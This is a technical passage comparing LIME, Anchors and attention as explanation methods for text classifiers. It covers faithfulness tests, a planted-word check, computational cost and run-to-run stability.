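Even a perfect score on a deletion test doesn't prove that the classifier ignored the other words. In an example by De Cao and colleagues, discussed in the supplement, a network decides whether a sequence contains more 8s than 1s. A single 8 is sufficient for the answer "more 8s", so a search for the smallest sufficient set returns one digit, even though the network counted all of them. Hase, Xie and Bansal reply that the problem is the goal of the search, and that anyone asking which words the model "used" must first define "used". Deletion tests measure how the output changes, which is only part of what people usually mean by faithfulness.

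In the table above, LIME did better than Anchors on all four scores, and its sufficiency was within about three points of the best possible. But Hase, Xie and Bansal limited both methods to 1,000 model calls per explanation, which can end an Anchors search early. They also set a maximum number of words, and an anchor shorter than that has fewer words with which to lower the probability. The comprehensiveness result is therefore weak evidence of whether the anchors were correct.

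LIME does not do as well on every task. In another dataset, the classifier decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For classifiers trained on inputs with some tokens hidden, keeping only the words LIME selected lowered the predicted probability by 27 points. Keeping only the words found by a direct search for sufficient words lowered it by 15 points, and the search used a quarter as many model calls. One likely reason for LIME's larger drop is that the decision depends on pairs of words, one from each sentence, which LIME's linear model cannot represent.

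In *On the Evaluation of the Plausibility and Faithfulness of Sentiment Analysis Explanations*, El Zini, Mansour and colleagues (2022) also found that classifiers are more accurate when given only LIME's words than when given only the anchors. They explained the predictions of eight sentiment classifiers on 1,973 film-review sentences, then fed each classifier only the highlighted words and measured its accuracy. BERT's accuracy was 92.6% on LIME's words, 87.6% on SHAP's and 67.3% on the anchors. Accuracy was highest on LIME's words for all eight classifiers and lowest on the anchors for six.

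The gap probably overstates LIME's advantage, because the researchers did not give each method the same number of words. In one example, LIME returned seven words of a 16-word sentence, whereas anchors often contain only one or two. An anchor is also only meant to keep the label when other words replace some of the missing ones, but the test gives the classifier a bare fragment such as "flashy", which is a different kind of input. Accuracy is also the wrong measure, because if one word causes the classifier to mislabel a sentence, a faithful explanation consists of that word, and feeding it back reproduces the mistake and lowers the score.

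El Zini and colleagues also report that LIME's words usually gave higher accuracy than the classifiers had achieved on complete texts, and suggest that these words concentrate the sentiment. But the comparison doesn't support this, because the figures for complete texts come from a different dataset of full-length reviews.

### Scores from other comparisons

Cesarini, Malandri and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI for Text Classification*, compared LIME and Anchors on 50 film reviews. The classifier was a linear model that used only word counts and was right 86% of the time. For LIME, they removed sets of words and correlated the change in the classifier's output with the sum of LIME's coefficients for those words. The correlation was 0.92 with a vocabulary of 10,000 words. For Anchors, the rules predicted a 0.65 share of cases correctly. The two scores are on different scales, so they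 cannot show which method is more faithful. LIME's high score is unsurprising because it fits a linear model to a classifier that is already linear.

An older and broader study, *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification* (Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues, 2020), tested LIME, SHAP-like sampling, single-word removal and several gradient methods, but neither attention nor Anchors. The researchers trained convolutional networks, recurrent networks and BERT on sentence pairs, film reviews and tweets, with five random seeds each. To measure faithfulness, they masked the highest-ranked 10% of tokens, then 20%, and so on up to 100%, and combined the losses in performance into one number, so they didn't have to choose a single number of words to mask. Gradient methods did best, and the researchers describe LIME and the other methods that alter the text as considerably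 less faithful.

LIME looks better in their summary table, where it has the highest score in two of nine combinations of model and dataset. On sentence pairs with BERT, it scored 0.81, compared with 0.20 for random highlights. But these scores average faithfulness with four other properties, including agreement with human annotators, so a high score is not evidence of faithfulness.

The tests in *EvalxNLP* don't produce a consistent ranking either. Dhaini and colleagues applied eight methods, including LIME but not attention or Anchors, to a multilingual relative of BERT that classifies film reviews. The table shows two of these methods. In the last two tests, which remove the most important tokens step by step, a lower score is better.

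| Test | LIME | Plain gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Soft comprehensiveness (higher is better) | 0.089, last of eight | 0.251, first |
| Soft sufficiency (lower is better) | 0.002, second | 0.001, first |
| Performance as top tokens are masked | 0.488, first | 0.501, fourth |
| Steepness of the decline as top tokens are dropped | 0.920, fourth | 0.956, last |

All four tests are supposed to measure faithfulness, yet plain gradients come first on two and last on another. Some of the differences are tiny, with only 0.027 between the best and worst methods on the masking test. Anyone who reads that a method is "the most faithful" should check which test produced that result and whether another would reverse it.

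Attention rarely appears in these comparisons. In the most relevant deletion result, described earlier, Eggen and colleagues found that raw attention ranked tokens notably worse than SHAP did. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of XAI Techniques for Encoder-Based Language Models* (Mersha, Yigezu and Kalita, 2025) compared attention with LIME and four other methods on five transformers, from TinyBERT to the much larger DeBERTa-xlarge, but did not include Anchors or a deletion test.

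The design of their consistency measure favors attention. They trained copies of a model from different random seeds and checked whether copies with similar attention weights also got similar explanations. Attention scored 0.9999 on every model and dataset, but a near-perfect score was almost guaranteed because the test compares attention weights with themselves. LIME's scores of 0.76 to 0.99 measure how closely its explanations follow differences in attention, which indicates quality only if attention is already trustworthy.

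### Agreement with other methods and with people

Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2021) argue in *Order in the Court* that LIME and attention should not be trusted just because they highlight the same words. They compared the rankings from LIME, attention and four other methods, though not Anchors, on 500 texts from each of five datasets. With DistilBERT, Kendall's tau between LIME and attention rollout was between 0.13 and 0.27. The methods other than attention agreed moderately with one another on a recurrent network (average tau 0.43), but much less on DistilBERT (0.11).

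Neely and colleagues argue that agreement doesn't measure quality, because one prediction can have several equally faithful rankings. More than one of these methods could therefore be close to the truth about DistilBERT even when they disagree. In the insult filter, for example, one method may highlight "idiot" and another "moron". The two explanations don't overlap, but either word is enough to produce the label.

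High agreement between methods is no more reliable as a guide. Two of the gradient methods agreed at 0.94 and 0.97 on film reviews with the recurrent network, largely because one is based on the other. LIME and Anchors both query the classifier on incomplete texts. If the classifier labels nearly all fragments negative, whatever they contain, both explanations will inherit that bias and may agree because of it. Since agreement is an unreliable guide, the correlations with gradients in the 2019 attention debate are also weaker evidence for or against attention. Disagreement is still a useful reason to look closer, because it shows that the methods are not interchangeable.

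Comparing an explanation with the words that people highlight measures plausibility rather than faithfulness. DeYoung and colleagues point out that a match does not establish whether the model relied on those words. Atanasova and colleagues found that classifiers whose explanations scored high on faithfulness did not necessarily score high on agreement with people, and vice versa.

In the study by El Zini and colleagues, LIME and Anchors each did better on one of the two qualities: LIME's words gave the highest accuracy, but anchors matched human highlights better. The human highlights were an uncertain standard, because in 934 of the 1,973 sentences no word was marked by all of the sentence's annotators. Mersha and colleagues found much closer agreement between people and LIME, with scores of 0.70 to 0.97 on film reviews against 0.07 to 0.17 for attention. This is a strong result for LIME's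 plausibility, on 100 reviews with three annotators, but it doesn't show which method describes the classifier better.

People's trust in an explanation is an even weaker guide to whether it reflects the classifier. Cesarini and colleagues asked people which of four explanations of a review's label they trusted most. Of 39 valid answers, 27 were for a logistic regression that imitates the classifier as a whole, two were for LIME and one was for Anchors. Participants preferred words that seemed related to films, whether or not those words had decided the review's label.

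### Planting a rule

Neely and colleagues advise against comparing rankings except when the correct ranking is known. The simplest way for users to create such a case is to write a short program that returns a high probability if a text contains certain words, and then run LIME and Anchors on it, as in the experiments on simple rules described earlier. This tests the software and its settings, but the program has no attention weights and, unlike a neural network, is as reliable on fragments as on whole texts.

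A more realistic check plants the rule in the training data:

1. Choose an ordinary word with no bearing on the task, such as "Tuesday" for film reviews. Remove it from all the training texts, then insert it at random positions in a tenth of them and label these positive, whatever they say.
2. Train a copy of the classifier on these texts with the usual settings.
3. Take new texts that the copy labels negative, insert the word and keep those whose label changes to positive. If few of them change, the copy has not learned the rule and the check cannot continue.
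4. Explain the predictions for the texts that changed. Count how often the word has LIME's largest coefficient, receives the most attention or appears in the anchor.
5. Explain the same texts with a classifier trained on the original data. The planted word should now rarely stand out.

Step 3 ensures that the planted word decided each label, since the same text without it got the opposite label. Step 5 detects methods that highlight the word because it is out of place in the sentence. For attention, the user should decide how to combine the heads and layers before looking at the results, because with 144 tables of weights, some combination will probably put the planted word first. With 100 texts, a success rate of 90% has a margin of error of about six percentage points.

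A single decisive word is easy for an explanation method to find. Neely and colleagues cite work by Yalcin and colleagues in which one version of SHAP became less accurate as the data grew more complex, so it is worth planting harder rules too. The next table shows what to expect for a text that contains both planted words, A and B, if the other words have little influence.

| The label is positive if the text contains | LIME, coefficients for "positive" | Anchors |
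|---|---|---|
| both A and B | positive and about equal | A, B |
| A or B | positive and about equal | either A or B |
| A, but not B | positive for A, negative for B | B (the label is negative) |

In the second row, an anchor with only one of the words is correct, so counting how often anchors contain A would understate the success of Anchors. In the third row, attention can at best highlight both words, because its weights have no sign. Repeating a planted word five times in some texts also tests whether Anchors drops a word that the rule requires.

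The most worrying error is when an explanation ranks a word highly even though it cannot have affected the prediction. Neely and colleagues mention an experiment by Camburu and colleagues in which LIME and SHAP ranked a token with zero contribution as the most relevant. To look for this error, a user can insert a second neutral word equally often in positive and negative training texts. The user can then confirm that adding or removing the word barely changes the trained copy's probabilities, and count how often each method ranks it among the top five words.

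## What each method costs to run

Checking 100 explanations with a planted rule takes 100 model calls for attention and 500,000 for LIME at its default settings. Anchors has no fixed number of calls because it samples until it has enough evidence.

### Counting the calls

Attention needs only the call that classifies the text, provided the weights are saved during that call. Combining heads and layers adds only a little arithmetic.

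LIME calls the classifier n times, once on the original text and the rest on perturbed texts. By default, n is 5,000, regardless of the text's length.

The number of classifier calls Anchors makes is roughly the number of candidates per round, times the number of samples per candidate, times the number of rounds. Suppose a text has 20 distinct words and the search runs for three rounds, keeping one candidate after each. It then compares 20 + 19 + 18 = 57 candidates. At an average of 100 samples each, that takes 5,700 calls, plus 100 to test the empty anchor at the start. If the search keeps ten candidates per round, as in the 2018 paper, it may compare up to 345, which would take 34,500 calls at the same average.

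The average of 100 is an assumption, and the true figure varies greatly because the search has no fixed number of rounds. In the source code of Seldon's Alibi library, the search first runs the classifier on 100 perturbed texts to test the empty anchor. It reuses these results for the single words, each of which appears in about half of the texts. Then it draws 100 more texts for each of two competing candidates, and repeats this until no other candidate is likely to be better than the current best by more than the tolerance. The table gives approximate call counts for a 20-word text, calculated from the formulas in the code and the default settings in *alibi.explainers.anchors.anchor_text*.

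| How the classifier behaves | Calls |
|---|---|
| The label never changes | 100 (the anchor is empty) |
| One word decides the label and the others have no effect | 100 to 300 |
| All 20 words have the same precision, about 0.75 | more than 10,000 in the first round |

In the last case, the calls serve to establish that no word is much better than the others. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that separating two candidates can take very many samples, and suggest widening the tolerance or limiting the number of samples. Alibi also generates 10,000 perturbed texts to estimate coverage, but doesn't run the classifier on them.

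### A budget at 10 milliseconds a call

The next table assumes that one call takes 10 milliseconds and that a batch of 100 texts takes 0.1 seconds, ten times faster than classifying them one by one. The real gain from batching depends on the hardware and the length of the texts.

| Method | Calls per explanation | One explanation | One, batched | 10,000 explanations | 10,000, batched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
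| Attention | 1 | 0.01 s | 0.01 s | 1.7 minutes | 10 seconds |
| LIME | 5,000 | 50 s | 5 s | 5.8 days | 14 hours |
| Anchors, one decisive word | 300 | 3 s | 0.3 s | 8.3 hours | 50 minutes |
| Anchors, three rounds | 5,800 | 58 s | 5.8 s | 6.7 days | 16 hours |

A five-second wait is acceptable for someone looking into a single complaint, but explaining every decision of a busy system with LIME or Anchors takes hundreds or thousands of times as much computing time as the classifications themselves.

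With a commercial model, the limit is usually money. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability*, estimate that 50 LIME explanations of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, cost over $100 with only 1,000 samples each. That is about $2 per explanation, or $10 with the default 5,000 samples. Their prompts included worked examples, so a prompt containing only a short review would cost less. Batching doesn't lower the bill if the provider charges by the amount of text.

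### A timing from 2019

In *Generating Token-Level Explanations for Natural Language Inference*, Thorne and colleagues (2019) timed all three methods on the same classifier. The classifier used an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, to decide whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it or does neither. For example, "The kids are frowning" contradicts "Children smiling and waving at a camera". The researchers ran each method on one processor thread and compared the words it highlighted with those that people had marked as essential to the answer. The table shows the F1 scores on a scale from 0 to 100.

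| Method | Seconds | F1, first sentence | F1, second sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.01 | 19.6 | 39.9 |
| Attention, trained with extra penalties | not reported | 22.2 | 57.8 |
| Anchors | 10 | 27.1 | 58.0 |
| LIME | 64 | 53.7 | 61.6 |
| Highlighting every word | none | about 31 | about 52 |

The last row is a baseline that highlights every word, so its scores follow from the share of words that people had marked, 18.5% in the first sentences and 35.2% in the second. Plain attention scored below this baseline in both, and Anchors scored below it in the first, where it found only 20% of the marked words. Only LIME clearly beat the baseline in both. These scores measure plausibility, not faithfulness.

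The penalties discouraged the network from spreading its attention evenly, and pushed at least one word in each sentence towards a high weight and at least one towards zero. This raised the score for the second sentence by 18 points, almost to the level of Anchors, without adding any calls. However, the penalties only work during training, so they can't help with an existing classifier. Thorne and colleagues also chose them to make attention look more like human highlights, so a gain in plausibility is to be expected.

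LIME and Anchors explain one text at a time, so the researchers ran each method once on each sentence in a pair. The paper gives the times as "per instance" in one place and "per sentence" in another. If 64 seconds covers both runs, LIME's 10,000 calls took 6.4 milliseconds each. At that speed, Anchors could make at most about 1,600 calls in its 10 seconds, for the two sentences together.

Later timings on transformers show a similar gap between attention and LIME. On BERT, Mihaila explained 19.2 texts per second with raw attention, 15.4 with rollout and 0.12 with LIME (about eight seconds per text). *LIPEx* (2023), which introduces a competing method, reports that LIME on BERT takes 15 seconds per text for short texts averaging 44 words, and more for longer ones.

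### Why LIME and Anchors change places

Anchors was about six times faster than LIME in the 2019 test, but almost seven times slower in the tests by Hase, Xie and Bansal, where it took 17 hours for 500 long texts and LIME took 2.5 hours.

Much of the difference comes from how many times each method calls the classifier. Thorne and colleagues used the default settings, so LIME always made its full number of calls, while Anchors could stop early. In the later test, both methods had the same limit of 1,000 calls per explanation, so Anchors lost its advantage but still had its other overhead.

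LIME can generate all its perturbed texts in advance and send them to the classifier in large batches, or divide them among several machines. Anchors uses the results of each batch to select which candidates to sample next, so the next batch can't start until the previous one finishes.

Producing the perturbed texts also takes time. Deleting words is almost instant, but Anchors can instead use a language model to replace them. *Accelerating the Global Aggregation of Local Explanations* (Mor, Belinkov and Kimelfeld, 2023) describes a version that uses DistilBERT to suggest 500 words for each gap and fill the gaps one after another. With a fast classifier, this can take longer than classifying the texts. *MAnchors* reports that plain Anchors took 32 seconds per short film review with a random forest as the classifier. A random forest runs quickly, so much of that time probably went into producing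 the texts.

Running time also depends on the quality of the code. Mor and colleagues needed almost two days to run the released Anchors software on 10,000 documents. Optimising the code cut this to just over an hour. A published running time can therefore reflect the software more than the method, so comparisons should report the number of calls to the classifier as well as the running time.

The time Anchors takes also depends on the text. Predictions close to the boundary between two labels tend to have longer anchors, which take more rounds to find. Ribeiro and colleagues report times from a few seconds to a few minutes per explanation. Running Anchors on about 50 typical texts and counting the calls is a useful test before a large job. A few slow texts can account for much of the total, so it helps to check the slowest as well as the average.

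### Batching and taking fewer samples

Batching is the first thing to try, because for LIME it changes only the speed. For Anchors, it involves a small trade-off. Drawing 100 texts at a time uses the hardware more efficiently, but if 40 would have been enough to decide the comparison, the other 60 calls only make the precision estimate more reliable.

Taking fewer samples reduces the number of calls to the classifier but makes the explanation worse. *LIPEx* compared LIME with 5,000 and 1,000 samples by deleting the top-ranked words and checking whether the classifier's label changed. With 1,000 samples, the label changed for a significantly smaller share of texts, so LIME was worse at finding the words that mattered. LIME's explanations also vary more from run to run when it uses fewer samples.

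Lowering the precision threshold or the confidence level, or widening the tolerance between candidates, shortens the Anchors search, but the resulting anchor is less certain to keep the label or to be the best available.

This can be acceptable when nobody needs the individual anchors. Mor and colleagues wanted a list of the words that most influence a classifier across a whole collection of documents. They lowered the precision threshold for words that had often been anchors in earlier documents, and skipped words that could no longer reach the top of the list. Together with other changes, this made the computation up to 30 times faster with little loss of quality. They also reduced the language model's suggestions from 500 to 50 per gap, which didn't worsen the results and sometimes improved them. Of the changes described here, only the reduction in suggestions would suit someone who wants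 a reliable anchor for a particular text.

### Reusing earlier anchors

*MAnchors* keeps the requirement for precision and instead avoids starting each search from nothing. It works as follows:

1. While searching for an anchor, store an early version of the rule that has a precision of at least 0.8 but does not yet meet the final threshold of 0.95.
2. For a new text, look for a similar one among those already explained. If there is none, run the ordinary search.
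3. If there is one, take its stored rule and replace each word with the word in the new text that is closest in meaning. A rule with "best", for example, might become a rule with "nice".
4. Continue the ordinary search from this rule, adding words until the precision reaches 0.95.

The savings were largest for the language models, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 2B, which have about eight billion and two billion parameters and need a lot of computation for each call.

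| Classifier and texts | Plain Anchors | With reuse | Reduction in samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, film reviews | 513 s | 59 s | 87% |
| Gemma 2 2B, film reviews | 270 s | 59 s | 78% |
| Gemma 2 2B, news articles | 259 s | 89 s | 66% |
| Random forest, film reviews | 32 s | 19 s | 32% |

At these speeds, explaining 10,000 reviews with Llama would take 59 days with plain Anchors and about seven with reuse. By the paper's definitions, its settings require only 40% confidence that an anchor meets the threshold, while the original Anchors paper used 95%. A stricter search would take longer with either version.

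Reuse makes the anchors slightly longer and less general. For Llama, the average length rose from 4.34 to 5.39 words, and coverage fell from 0.10 to 0.09. For Gemma, coverage fell from 0.17 to 0.13 on film reviews and from 0.50 to 0.48 on news. This happens when the earlier text is not similar enough, because the search then starts with words that contribute little and has to add others to reach the threshold. Requiring greater similarity reduces this problem, but fewer texts can then use a stored rule.

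The method also needs a steady supply of similar texts. The store starts empty, and the slow initial phase lasted for up to 100 texts per category. Someone with a single text to explain gains nothing. An anchor can also depend on which texts came earlier, so two people with different stores may get different anchors for the same prediction.

### Explaining a cheaper model instead

Liu and colleagues cut the cost of LIME by running it on a small model in place of the large, expensive one. They first check that the small model suits the task by testing, on up to 50 texts, whether its explanations predict the large model's answers to perturbed texts at least 90% as accurately as explanations made from the large model. Then, for every text, they check that the two models give the same label. If the labels differ, they explain the large model directly.

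For GPT-4o, this cut the cost of LIME by an average factor of 8.7 on film reviews and 3.4 on multiple-choice questions. The explanations were over 90% as accurate as those made directly.

Two models can still give the same label for different reasons. If only the large model has learned to rely on an irrelevant word, an explanation of the small one will miss it. The initial check would catch this if the word mattered in many texts, but probably not if it mattered in only a few. A stand-in is therefore a poor way to find the peculiarities of one model. Liu and colleagues also expect the match to weaken on tasks that require complex reasoning.

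### Training a model to predict explanations

Another approach is to compute explanations for some texts in the usual way, then train a second model on them to predict explanations for new texts. Researchers call this amortization because it spreads the initial computation over many later explanations.

Yang, Yin and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Shapley Values Estimation by Amortization for Text Classification*, trained a model to predict Shapley values, rather than LIME coefficients, for BERT classifiers. On restaurant reviews, their model took less than 0.05 seconds per explanation. The usual version of SHAP took 3.5 seconds with 200 samples and 33 seconds with 2,000, on the same type of graphics card.

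The predictions were only moderately accurate. Their rank correlation with the reference explanations was 0.61 for restaurant reviews and 0.42 for sentence pairs. SHAP with 2,000 samples did worse on the reviews (0.51) and better on the sentence pairs (0.60). The trained model can miss rare words that matter in a particular text. Yang and colleagues reduced this problem by refining the prediction with a few real samples. Adding the words of the text back one at a time, in five random orders, raised the correlations to 0.71 and 0.57 and took about five calls per word.

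The preparation is slow. Yang and colleagues found that about 5,000 reference explanations were enough for good results, but each one took 184 seconds to compute for the restaurant reviews, or almost 11 days in total on one graphics card. In the same time, the card could have explained about 27,500 reviews directly using SHAP with 2,000 samples. For a single job of 10,000 texts, using SHAP directly would therefore have been faster than training such a model.

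Reference explanations that take less compute change this calculation. *Stochastic Amortization* (2024) finds that producing them takes most of the compute, while one pass of training takes only about as much as 3.65 extra samples per training example. The method trains on noisy explanations made from random samples, as *Selective Explanations* (2024) describes. This can work because random errors in different examples partly cancel out, but a consistent error in the reference explanations would carry over to the predictions.

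Once trained, the model always gives the same explanation for the same text, though that explanation may be wrong. Retraining the model gives somewhat different results. Two versions trained on the same data with different random seeds had a rank correlation of about 0.76. A classifier that changes substantially also needs new reference explanations, so the approach suits a stable classifier that handles many texts.

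Mihaila's network is designed to produce plausible explanations and needs no reference explanations. It can explain 13.9 texts per second, over 100 times as many as LIME. None of these trained models can replace Anchors, because they predict a score for each word rather than a set of words that keeps the label fixed.

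## How much explanations change when the method is run again

LIME and Anchors choose their perturbed texts at random, so two people who explain the same prediction with the same settings can get different explanations. An explanation can also change when someone edits the text or updates the model, and Knab and colleagues point out that users often cannot tell where the instability comes from. Running the method again with the same text, model and settings isolates the effect of chance.

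### The rerun test

The test has four steps:

1. Fix the text, the classifier and all the settings, including the sample count, the bandwidth and the number of words shown. Switch off dropout and any other random feature that the network needs only during training.
2. Explain the prediction ten times, each time with a different random seed. If all ten explanations are identical, the software may be setting the seed itself.
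3. Compare every run with every other run, which makes 45 pairs, and average their top-5 overlap or RBO.
4. Do the same for a few dozen texts of different lengths, including some on which the classifier is confident and some on which it is unsure. Report the least stable texts as well as the average.

Counting how often each word reaches the top five also helps, because an average doesn't show which words to trust. This takes at least ten runs. If a word reaches the top five in all ten, one can be 95% confident only that it would do so in more than about 74% of runs, since 0.74¹⁰ is roughly 0.05. If it does so in all of 30 runs, the figure rises to 90%.

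The overlap should be checked at more than one depth. In *S-LIME*, Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021) ran LIME 20 times on a random forest's prediction about a breast tumour, based on numerical measurements. The same two features ranked in the top two in every run, so the top-2 overlap was perfect. But the average agreement on first place was 0.61, which corresponds to one feature ranking first in 15 runs and the other in five. These swaps would lower the RBO.

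Overlap scores also depend on the length of the text. Two random selections of five words share half of them on average in a text with ten distinct words, but only about 3% in a text with 150. An overlap of 0.8 is therefore much better evidence of stability in a long text than in a short one. Some studies use the Jaccard index instead, which gives lower numbers for the same lists. Two top-five lists with four words in common have an overlap of 0.8 and a Jaccard index of 4/6, or 0.67.

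A text's attention weights stay the same unless someone retrains the model, so running the method again gives the same explanation. Zhou and colleagues call repeatability the most important property of any explanation technique, but a repeatable explanation can still be unfaithful to the model. A program that always listed a text's words in alphabetical order would also be perfectly repeatable. Repeatability is better seen as a minimum requirement for methods that use random samples. If LIME's top word changes from run to run, a single run is poor evidence about which word matters most.

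Ten LIME runs with default settings take 50,000 model calls. An approximation called the bootstrap needs only one run, because it reuses the stored results. It draws 5,000 texts at random from the original 5,000, allowing repeats, so some texts appear more than once and others not at all. It then fits the surrogate to this new collection. Repeating both steps 100 times gives 100 explanations, and the differences between them approximate the differences between real runs.

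### Why LIME's coefficients vary

The classifier gives the same probability for the same text each time, so LIME's variation comes entirely from which perturbed texts it draws. If the classifier were exactly linear in the presence of words, the surrogate would fit every perturbed text perfectly, and any large sample would give practically the same coefficients. The variation therefore depends on s, the standard deviation of the differences between the classifier's probabilities and the surrogate's predictions. The value of s is larger when the classifier depends on combinations of words or when the surrogate leaves out words with real influence.

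A simple case shows how s and the sample count n determine the noise. When the text is long and the bandwidth is very wide, all perturbed texts have nearly equal weights. Only the texts that keep exactly one of two words, A and B, then help to rank the two words' coefficients. LIME deletes a random share t of the words, and every share is about equally likely. The chance that it keeps A and deletes B is t(1 − t), which averages 1/6 over all values of t. About n/6 texts therefore keep only A, and another n/6 keep only B.

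The other words appear equally often in both groups, apart from chance. The difference between the two coefficients is therefore roughly the difference between the groups' average probabilities, after the surrogate has allowed for the other words. An average over n/6 errors has a variance of s² ÷ (n/6), or 6s²/n. With two such groups,

variance of (β_A − β_B) ≈ 6s²/n + 6s²/n = 12s²/n

The exact formulas in the supplement to Mardaoui and Garreau give the same result, with a factor of 12d/(d + 1) for a text with d distinct words.

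Suppose, using invented numbers, that s is 0.2 and that an unlimited sample would put A's coefficient 0.01 above B's. With 5,000 perturbed texts, the difference has a standard deviation of √(12 × 0.04/5,000), or about 0.0098. This is about as large as the gap, so about one run in seven puts the words in the wrong order. The table shows the chance of a wrong order for other gaps and sample counts, assuming normally distributed noise.

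| True gap between the coefficients | n = 500 | n = 5,000 | n = 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 37% | 15% | 2% |
| 0.02 | 26% | 2% | below 0.1% |
| 0.05 | 5% | below 0.1% | below 0.1% |

Two runs disagree about the order more often than a single run gets it wrong. For a gap of 0.01, they disagree 26% of the time with 5,000 samples and 47% of the time with 500, close to the 50% expected if the order were random. At the same gap, reducing a single run's chance of getting the order wrong to 5% would take about 13,000 samples.

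Unequal weights add noise, because texts with little weight contribute little information. If the errors are equally large for all perturbed texts, the factor of 12 rises to about 16 at the default bandwidth of 0.25 and to about 45 at 0.1. The 15% in the table then becomes 19% at the default bandwidth. Using a narrow bandwidth to see how words affect the prediction close to the original text therefore requires a larger sample.

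The factor barely depends on text length, but longer texts can still give less stable explanations because they contain more words with similar small coefficients. The fifth-largest coefficient may exceed the sixth and seventh by much less than 0.01, so which of those words appears in a top-five list depends on chance.

### The worst-case guarantee

Mardaoui and Garreau's theorem about LIME's limit also states a sample size that is certain to be large enough. For a classifier whose outputs lie between 0 and 1, the coefficients come within ε of their limit with probability at least 1 − η if n is at least a constant times

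d⁹ × exp(10/ν²) × log(8d/η) / ε²

where ν is the bandwidth. Doubling the number of distinct words from 30 to 60 multiplies the first term by 512. At the default bandwidth, the second term alone is about 3 × 10⁶⁹, so no one could ever run the classifier that often.

This bound is too loose to help in choosing n, because it must hold for every classifier with bounded outputs and for all the coefficients at once, and its proof combines several pessimistic estimates. Mardaoui and Garreau suspect that the dependence on the number of words is weaker than the bound implies, since LIME's coefficients did not become much noisier on longer texts in their experiments. The formula 12s²/n is more useful for planning, but it requires an estimate of s, which one can get from the surrogate's errors in a first run. One can also skip the formula and compare real runs.

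### Measurements on BERT-type classifiers

Burger and colleagues (2023) measured LIME's variation in two ways, using classifiers based on BERT and its variants RoBERTa and DistilBERT. They used the ELI5 library's implementation of LIME, so their figures may not carry over exactly to the official package.

In the first measurement, they varied the sample count between 1,000 and 7,000 perturbed texts and compared each explanation with one generated for the same text at the default count of 5,000.

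| Texts | Average length | Average similarity | Lowest similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences labelled for gender bias | 11 tokens | 82.0% | 75.5% |
| Descriptions of symptoms | 29 tokens | 84.0% | 72.9% |
| Film reviews | 230 tokens | 71.5% | 67.3% |

Explanations of the film reviews were the least stable. Below about 4,000 samples, even small changes in the sample count clearly changed them. Explanations of the short texts remained fairly stable with far fewer samples than the default. Burger and colleagues therefore criticise an earlier study for using only 500 samples, which they say greatly exaggerates LIME's instability.

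The second measurement was a rerun of LIME on the same text, with the same classifier and sample count. It serves as a baseline for the tests with reworded texts, because a change in the explanation can be attributed to the rewording only if it is larger than the change from running LIME again. The table shows the share of top words from the first run that were also top words in the second.

| Texts | Samples | Top words compared | DistilBERT | BERT | RoBERTa |
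|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender bias | 1,500 | 2 | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Symptoms | 2,500 | 3 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| Film reviews | 4,500 | 5 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.82 |

On average, just under one of the top five words for a film review changed from one run to the next. The order of the words was less stable. Their average rank correlation between runs, counting negative values as zero, was 0.66 for DistilBERT, 0.52 for BERT and 0.48 for RoBERTa. A user can therefore put some trust in the list of top words but much less in their order.

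The 71.5% from the first measurement and the 83% from the second measure different things. The first includes the effect of changing the sample count, and the paper doesn't say which similarity measure it used there. The rows of the second table aren't directly comparable either, because both the sample count and the number of words differ, but within a row only the classifier changes. On the symptom descriptions, RoBERTa's explanations were clearly less stable than DistilBERT's, although RoBERTa was the more accurate classifier. Stable LIME explanations for one model therefore don't guarantee stable explanations for another.

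Burger and colleagues do not settle what causes the instability. The calculation above suggests checking how badly the surrogate fits and how close together the top coefficients are. Both can be checked after a single run.

### Why Anchors can give several right answers

When two LIME runs give different coefficients for the same prediction, at least one set differs from what a very large sample would give. Two different anchors for the same prediction, however, can both be correct.

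The insult filter from the section on LIME flags any message with "idiot" or "moron". If a message contains both words, each alone is a perfect anchor. If the software picks between them at random, two runs return the same anchor half the time, and otherwise their anchors have no words in common. With four equally good anchors, two runs would return the same one a quarter of the time. LIME would give both insults similar coefficients, and their order might change between runs, but both would normally stay near the top of the list.

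Such ties are common when the classifier is confident, because changing a confident prediction usually requires removing many words. An exhaustive search would settle most ties by taking the most precise of the shortest anchors. *A Sea of Words* notes that the official software skips this step, so it picks among tied anchors at random.

The experiments described earlier support this explanation. A logistic model's anchors most closely matched the words predicted by theory when its predictions were uncertain. A ten-layer neural network showed the same pattern on film reviews, with an average Jaccard index of 0.55 for all positive predictions and 0.81 for those with a probability below 0.75. The 0.55 average includes the uncertain predictions, so the average for confident predictions alone must be lower.

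These figures compare each anchor with a predicted ranking, so they don't measure how often two runs agree. They are consistent with a random choice among ties, but an anchor could differ from the prediction and still be the same in every run.

Reruns in the paper's appendix show that the variation depends heavily on the text. In the experiment where the irrelevant word "indie" sometimes appeared, 100 runs on a single text produced at least ten different anchors. The restaurant reviews average 11 words, and for half of them the agreement between the anchor and the predicted words was identical in all ten runs. This suggests that the software usually found the same anchor. The appendix describes Anchors as less stable on the Yelp reviews, which average 133 words. On those reviews, the official software's anchors for a logistic model had a Jaccard index of 0.71 with those from an exhaustive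 search, compared with 0.90 on the restaurant reviews.

Sampling error is the other source of variation. Suppose an anchor's true precision is 0.9375, as for "good" in the review with four occurrences of "very". In a sample of 100 perturbed texts, there is about a 40% chance that at least 95 would keep the same label, so that the anchor would seem to meet the threshold. Anchors reduces these errors by drawing extra samples in borderline cases, but an anchor can still pass in one run and fail in the next.

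To check whether two anchors are both correct, one can test each on 1,000 new perturbed texts that contain it. This estimates a precision near 0.95 to within about 1.4 percentage points. If both pass, the prediction has at least two sufficient explanations, and a report should list both. If one clearly fails, it was the result of sampling error. Running Anchors ten times and listing every anchor that passes this test gives a more complete explanation than any single run.

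### Remedies that reduce or measure the noise

Fixing the random seed makes LIME return the same explanation each time. This helps others check the work, but it doesn't make the explanation more accurate. Someone could also try several seeds and report only the result they like. In the illustration with a 15% chance of a wrong order, someone who tried ten seeds would have an 80% chance of finding at least one that ranks B above A. A published explanation should therefore include the results from other seeds.

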